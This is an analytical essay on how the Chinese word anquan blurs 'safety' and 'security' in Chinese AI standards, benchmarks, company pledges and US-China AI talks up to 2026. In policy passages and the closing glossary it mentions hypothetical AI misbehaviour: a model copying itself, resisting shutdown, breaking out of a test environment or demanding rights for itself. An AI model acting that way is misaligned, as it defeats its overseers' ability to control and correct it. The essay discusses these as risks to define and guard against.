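One requirement in the final standard concerns how companies train their models. In a shortened translation, it reads, "In training, the *anquan* of generated content shall be a main measure of quality." The table shows what an English reader would probably infer from each of four ways of translating *anquan*.

| Rendering | What an English reader would infer |
|---|---|
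| "the safety of generated content" | Companies must train models not to give dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a weapon or harmful medical advice. |
| "the security of generated content" | The output must not leak secrets or contain code that hackers can exploit. A reader who follows Chinese politics might think of national security. |
| "the safety and security of generated content" | Companies must measure two qualities, and a model could pass on one and fail on the other. |
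| "the safety/security of generated content" | The drafters were vague, or the translator couldn't tell what they meant. |

"Safety" describes the method well. The Standardization Administration of China suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, adjusting the model and testing it again, which is close to what Western developers call safety training. But the word is misleading about the content, because few English readers would take it to include separatism or damage to the national image. "Security" might point a China specialist toward the political content, but most other readers would think of hacking.

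The slash would be a poor choice here because the drafters were specific. For generated content to pass on anquan, the next part of the standard requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of all 31 listed risks. A translator can write "safety (安全, anquan)" and add a note that it means content free of those risks, many of them political, discriminatory or commercial. This keeps CSET's word but replaces CSET's explanation about accidents with the drafters' own test.

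## What the ambiguity does to claims and to dialogue

Readers who misunderstand anquan tend to make one of two mistakes. Some see "safety" in the title of a Chinese standard and conclude that Beijing regulates frontier AI risks, when most of the rules concern political and other unwelcome content. Others know how much censorship is done in the name of anquan and dismiss a Chinese warning about bioweapons or loss of control as more of the same.

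Readers can make both mistakes with Chinese model tests. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, runs a testing platform called FlagEval with a "safety and values" category. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to foreign AI safety institutes (AISIs), this category includes both content "harmful to the national image" and help with cyberattacks and other crimes. A reader can't tell from the category's name whether a model scored well by refusing to write malware or by being careful about the Party.

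CAICT's benchmark carries the opposite risk. Its item on "appeals for rights" sounds like censorship of talk about human rights. But CAICT also tests for "anti-human inclinations", so the survey treats the item as a possible sign of concern about loss of control. On that reading, the testers are presumably looking for models that demand rights for themselves.

### Are Chinese and Western concerns converging?

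Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Sheehan argued that the official Chinese idea of AI safety had begun to include international concerns such as existential risk. His Carnegie colleague Scott Singer saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in the two countries. Alex Colville quoted all three in his July 2025 article for China Media Project and argued that they overstated the agreement, because Chinese rules on "AI safety" put the regime's political security first.

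Singer's evidence included a pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI. Its Chinese title is 人工智能安全承诺 (rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo), "AI anquan commitments", and the English version uses the phrase "AI safety and security". The companies proposed a system for testing models. Singer took this as a sign that they, like Western developers, wanted safeguards against catastrophic risks.

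Colville looked at the same companies' other work on anquan. Ten of the 17 signatories helped to draft the generative AI standard, which has a long list of forbidden content. Work on that standard had begun by February 2024, so all 17 knew what regulators meant by anquan when they signed the pledge. The pledge and the standard both include red-teaming, in which testers put provocative questions to a model. A set of sample questions, partly written by one of the standard's main drafting bodies, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public art as a possible form of extremism. Colville concluded that the standard is probably a fair guide to what "safety and security" primarily means in the pledge.

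Ten of the 17 signatories helped write the tests, which shows that the signatories were familiar with the political sense of the word but is weaker evidence of what they meant in the pledge. A company can't legally launch a model in China without satisfying the CAC, so large developers have good reason to help write the tests whatever else they worry about. Ten might well have done so even if all 17 had signed with loss of control in mind. A record of which tests for weapons knowledge or deception the companies have run since signing would be better evidence.

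Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes and added official talking points. Zhipu's model also denied that there was any "democratization process" in Taiwan. Colville reached the DeepSeek model through an outside provider, which suggests its answer came from the model itself rather than a filter in DeepSeek's app.

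This is a very small test. Colville reports two questions, gives only one model's answer to the second, and has no Western model for comparison. The answers show that political controls can affect users who write in English, but not whether the developers also worry about frontier AI risks. A company can train a model to avoid separatism and also test whether it helps with pathogens.

### What Carnegie found in Framework 2.0

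Three months later, Sheehan and Singer published an analysis of version 2.0 of TC260's framework. They found nearly thirty risks in it, with political content still prominent. But the drafters had also included the risk of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive data from those fields out of training. To address loss of control over AI itself, the drafters wanted humans to keep the final decision and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the new version brought existential risks into policy considerations.

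These passages aren't just censorship under another name. They could still be diplomacy meant to reassure foreigners, and the official English translation gives this reading some support. Sheehan and Singer considered it and concluded that the main audience was domestic. The CAC released the framework during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese technical standards. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

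But the framework is not binding, and some of its countermeasures are limited. The drafters warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but proposed little more than better assessment of the flaws they pass on. Sheehan and Singer called this response unsatisfying.

Much of this is compatible with Colville's article. Sheehan and Singer don't expect political content to stop being the main driver of the binding rules, and Colville writes that scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. Clark's sentence is defensible if he meant that the risks he worries about are also on Chinese lists, but wrong if he meant that Chinese regulators give them the same priority.

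Remarks Sheehan made in May 2026 help explain how both sides can be right. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview on the China and technology podcast ChinaTalk, he said he had asked people involved in Framework 2.0 what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant for policy. They said the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. He also said Chinese companies test for frontier AI risks far less than American ones because they have so many government requirements to meet that they don't add voluntary tests. If he is right, anquan in the sense of content security may be crowding out anquan in the sense of frontier safety.

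Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a danger, not about translation. Colville regards political control of AI as a danger in itself, because a government can use it to shape what people believe. He notes that Benjamin Hilton, who writes on AI safety strategy, counts this among the catastrophic risks of AI. Someone who accepts that argument will see the Chinese standard as a threat to safety even if its drafters also worry about bioweapons.

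### China's counterparts to foreign safety institutes

The same mixture of meanings makes it hard to say which Chinese body corresponds to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in late 2023. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* looked for organisations close to the government that did at least one of the institutes' main jobs: technical research and testing, standards, and international cooperation. The survey recommends five for foreign institutes to approach, and a different mix of them for each job:

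- CAICT for evaluations;
- the Shanghai AI Lab for technical research, evaluations and cooperation;
- TC260 for standards;
- BAAI and an institute at Tsinghua University for cooperation.

Whether to engage with the CAC is a more awkward choice for foreign institutes. The survey calls it an undesirable counterpart because it is China's main online censor. But it is also the body most likely to block a dangerous model, since companies need its review before they offer generative AI to the public. An institute that avoids the CAC therefore has no contact with the regulator that has the most power over releases.

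The word "safety" in an organization's name is a poor guide to what the organization does. The survey found new municipal bodies in Beijing and Shanghai with "AI safety" in their names, and a Chinese AI Safety Network whose website was only in English.

A more official candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which a group of Chinese experts launched on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name puts "development" first, as the Party's formula does, while its English name puts "safety" first, using the word that foreign institutes share. The Chinese name also calls the body a 研究网络 (yanjiu wangluo), or "research network", where the English has only "association".

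It is better described as a network. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found a coalition of existing institutions whose main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear set up to test models itself. Its leaders said it had the government's support, which the researchers found credible, although the exact relationship was unclear. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little connection to AI, and the researchers suggest it may be there to represent the "development" in the coalition's name.

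The group concentrates on catastrophic risks, so "safety" in its English name describes its subject accurately. But a foreign official who expects a Chinese version of the British institute, with its own testers and a clear place in government, will be disappointed.

### When English names go into Chinese

The distinction between "safety" and "security" disappears when both are translated into Chinese as anquan. To find Chinese discussion of AI safety institutes, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* searched for 人工智能安全研究所 (rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo) and 人工智能安全研究院 (rengong zhineng anquan yanjiuyuan). The two terms differ only in the word for "institute", and either would work equally well for "AI Security Institute", the new name of Britain's AI Safety Institute. If a Chinese news report on the renaming used anquan for both "safety" and "security", the old and new names would be identical.

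A journalist can avoid this by printing the English names or by using a narrower word such as 安保 (anbao), which suggests guarding. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses anbao in its Chinese publications, where nuclear safety is 核安全 (he anquan) and nuclear security is 核安保 (he anbao). Usage varies even in that field, and Chinese officials called the Nuclear Security Summits 核安全峰会, with anquan. The American institute's change of name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is easier to translate, because a Chinese reader can see that "safety" was dropped.

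The ambiguity causes less confusion in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists. Their Chinese name, AI安全国际对话 (AI anquan guoji duihua), could equally mean "international dialogues on AI security". But the participants publish joint statements, and the one from the Beijing meeting makes clear that they mean safety, since they discussed "catastrophic or even existential risks" from misuse and loss of control.

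### What the two governments called their talks in 2026

American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks then lapsed. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume them, and neither put "safety" or "security" in the name. The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), called this a "government-to-government dialogue on AI". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", and Trump spoke of "guardrails".

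The first new exchange took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to a commerce ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington. The Chinese account of his talks with Trump, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), doesn't use anquan in its passage on AI. Xi proposed that the two countries prevent AI from being 滥用恶用 (lanyong eyong), "misused and put to malicious use", and keep the technology under human control. His proposal was clearer about the risks than many Chinese texts that use the word anquan.

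The leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but the two sides described the dialogue in different terms. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes talks on "AI-related risks and benefits", which matches the Chinese wording, 风险和惠益 (fengxian he huiyi), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the same talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

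The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Chinese officials did not adopt the new term, and three days later their spokesperson was still using the term AI, as the headline of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) shows.

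The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Trump calls for cooperation on farm products, energy and 超级智能 (chaoji zhineng), "super intelligence", while Xi uses the ordinary word for AI. "Superintelligence" usually means machines far more capable than people. A Chinese reader could think Trump had offered to work with China on such machines, when he may only have meant AI.

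This time Xi did use anquan, calling on both countries to 防范人工智能安全风险 (fangfan rengong zhineng anquan fengxian). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) translates this as "guard against safety risks" of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses "safety" in the headline and "security risks" in the line below it. In the same sentence, Xi went on to say that AI must always remain under human control, which is more helpful for understanding anquan here than either translation.

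But "human control" is also broad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's accounts of the meeting, in both languages, don't mention military decisions. Xi's words could cover such decisions, but could equally refer to a model that resists being shut down.

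### Has the word ever derailed a talk?

Nothing in these statements suggests that anquan held up the talks, and people who have described the talks blame politics. In the ChinaTalk interview, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the National Security Council under President Biden, recalled that Beijing at first rebuffed the subject, partly out of anger at American export controls. Under Trump, the resistance came from Washington. Vice President Vance and other senior officials mocked AI safety as a construct, which in Gewirtz's view ruled out talks on it. The English term "AI safety" may therefore have done more damage than anquan. Gewirtz thought the officials changed their minds because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming capabilities.

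The word 安全 could still cause misunderstandings once officials start to write detailed commitments, and the channel for "AI-related incidents" is a likely place for them. CBS News called it an "AI safety channel" in its headline, and most English readers would expect it to carry news of models that escape or attack something. But TC260's emergency guidelines of 2025 count an outbreak of forbidden content as an incident and don't mention loss of control. If Chinese officials started from those guidelines, they could send the Americans unwanted reports about forbidden content and leave out the loss-of-control incidents the Americans wanted to hear about.

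Talks on AI anquan could also turn to chips. TC260 lists supply chain risks under AI anquan, and the Fudan essay describes Chinese fears that American chips might contain backdoors. An American who agreed to discuss "AI security" might expect to talk about stolen models but find export controls on the agenda.

### Naming the risk and agreeing on terms

The simplest precaution is to name the risk rather than the category. "How do you test whether a model helps with pathogens?" means much the same in both languages, while "How do you approach AI safety?" may get an answer about whatever the respondent's office does. Sheehan recommends that technical staff from each side discuss how they test for particular dangers. He admits that this is delicate, since knowing how to test for a capability can help someone build it.

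Even a named risk may need more detail. Bessent wanted to keep models from non-state actors. Sheehan suggested in the same interview that China worries less than the United States does about foreign terrorists and more about the United States itself. Gewirtz and the host disagreed, citing the Party's habit of planning for the worst. Whoever is right, two delegations that agree to prevent "misuse" should check whether they mean misuse by the same actors.

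A shared glossary would record the answers. A post by a Chinese state-media account, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, drew on conversations with people close to the talks and put definitions first among the tasks for the round planned for November. Its author asked what counts as a "major risk" and which behaviour by a model amounts to serious loss of control, and argued that the two countries can't coordinate until they agree. A useful glossary might begin with these terms:

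| English | Chinese | What the two sides need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 失控 (shikong) | Which behaviour is serious enough to count, such as a model copying itself or resisting shutdown |
| Misuse | 滥用 (lanyong) | Whether the term covers governments or only criminals and terrorists |
| AI-related incident | 人工智能相关事件 (rengong zhineng xiangguan shijian) | Which events one side must report, and how quickly |
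| Content security | 内容安全 (neirong anquan) | Whether it belongs in the talks at all |

Each entry should include a case that counts and one that doesn't, because the same disagreement can stay hidden behind a general definition. Under "AI-related incident", for example, the negotiators might count a model that breaks out of a test environment but not a chatbot that insults a head of state.
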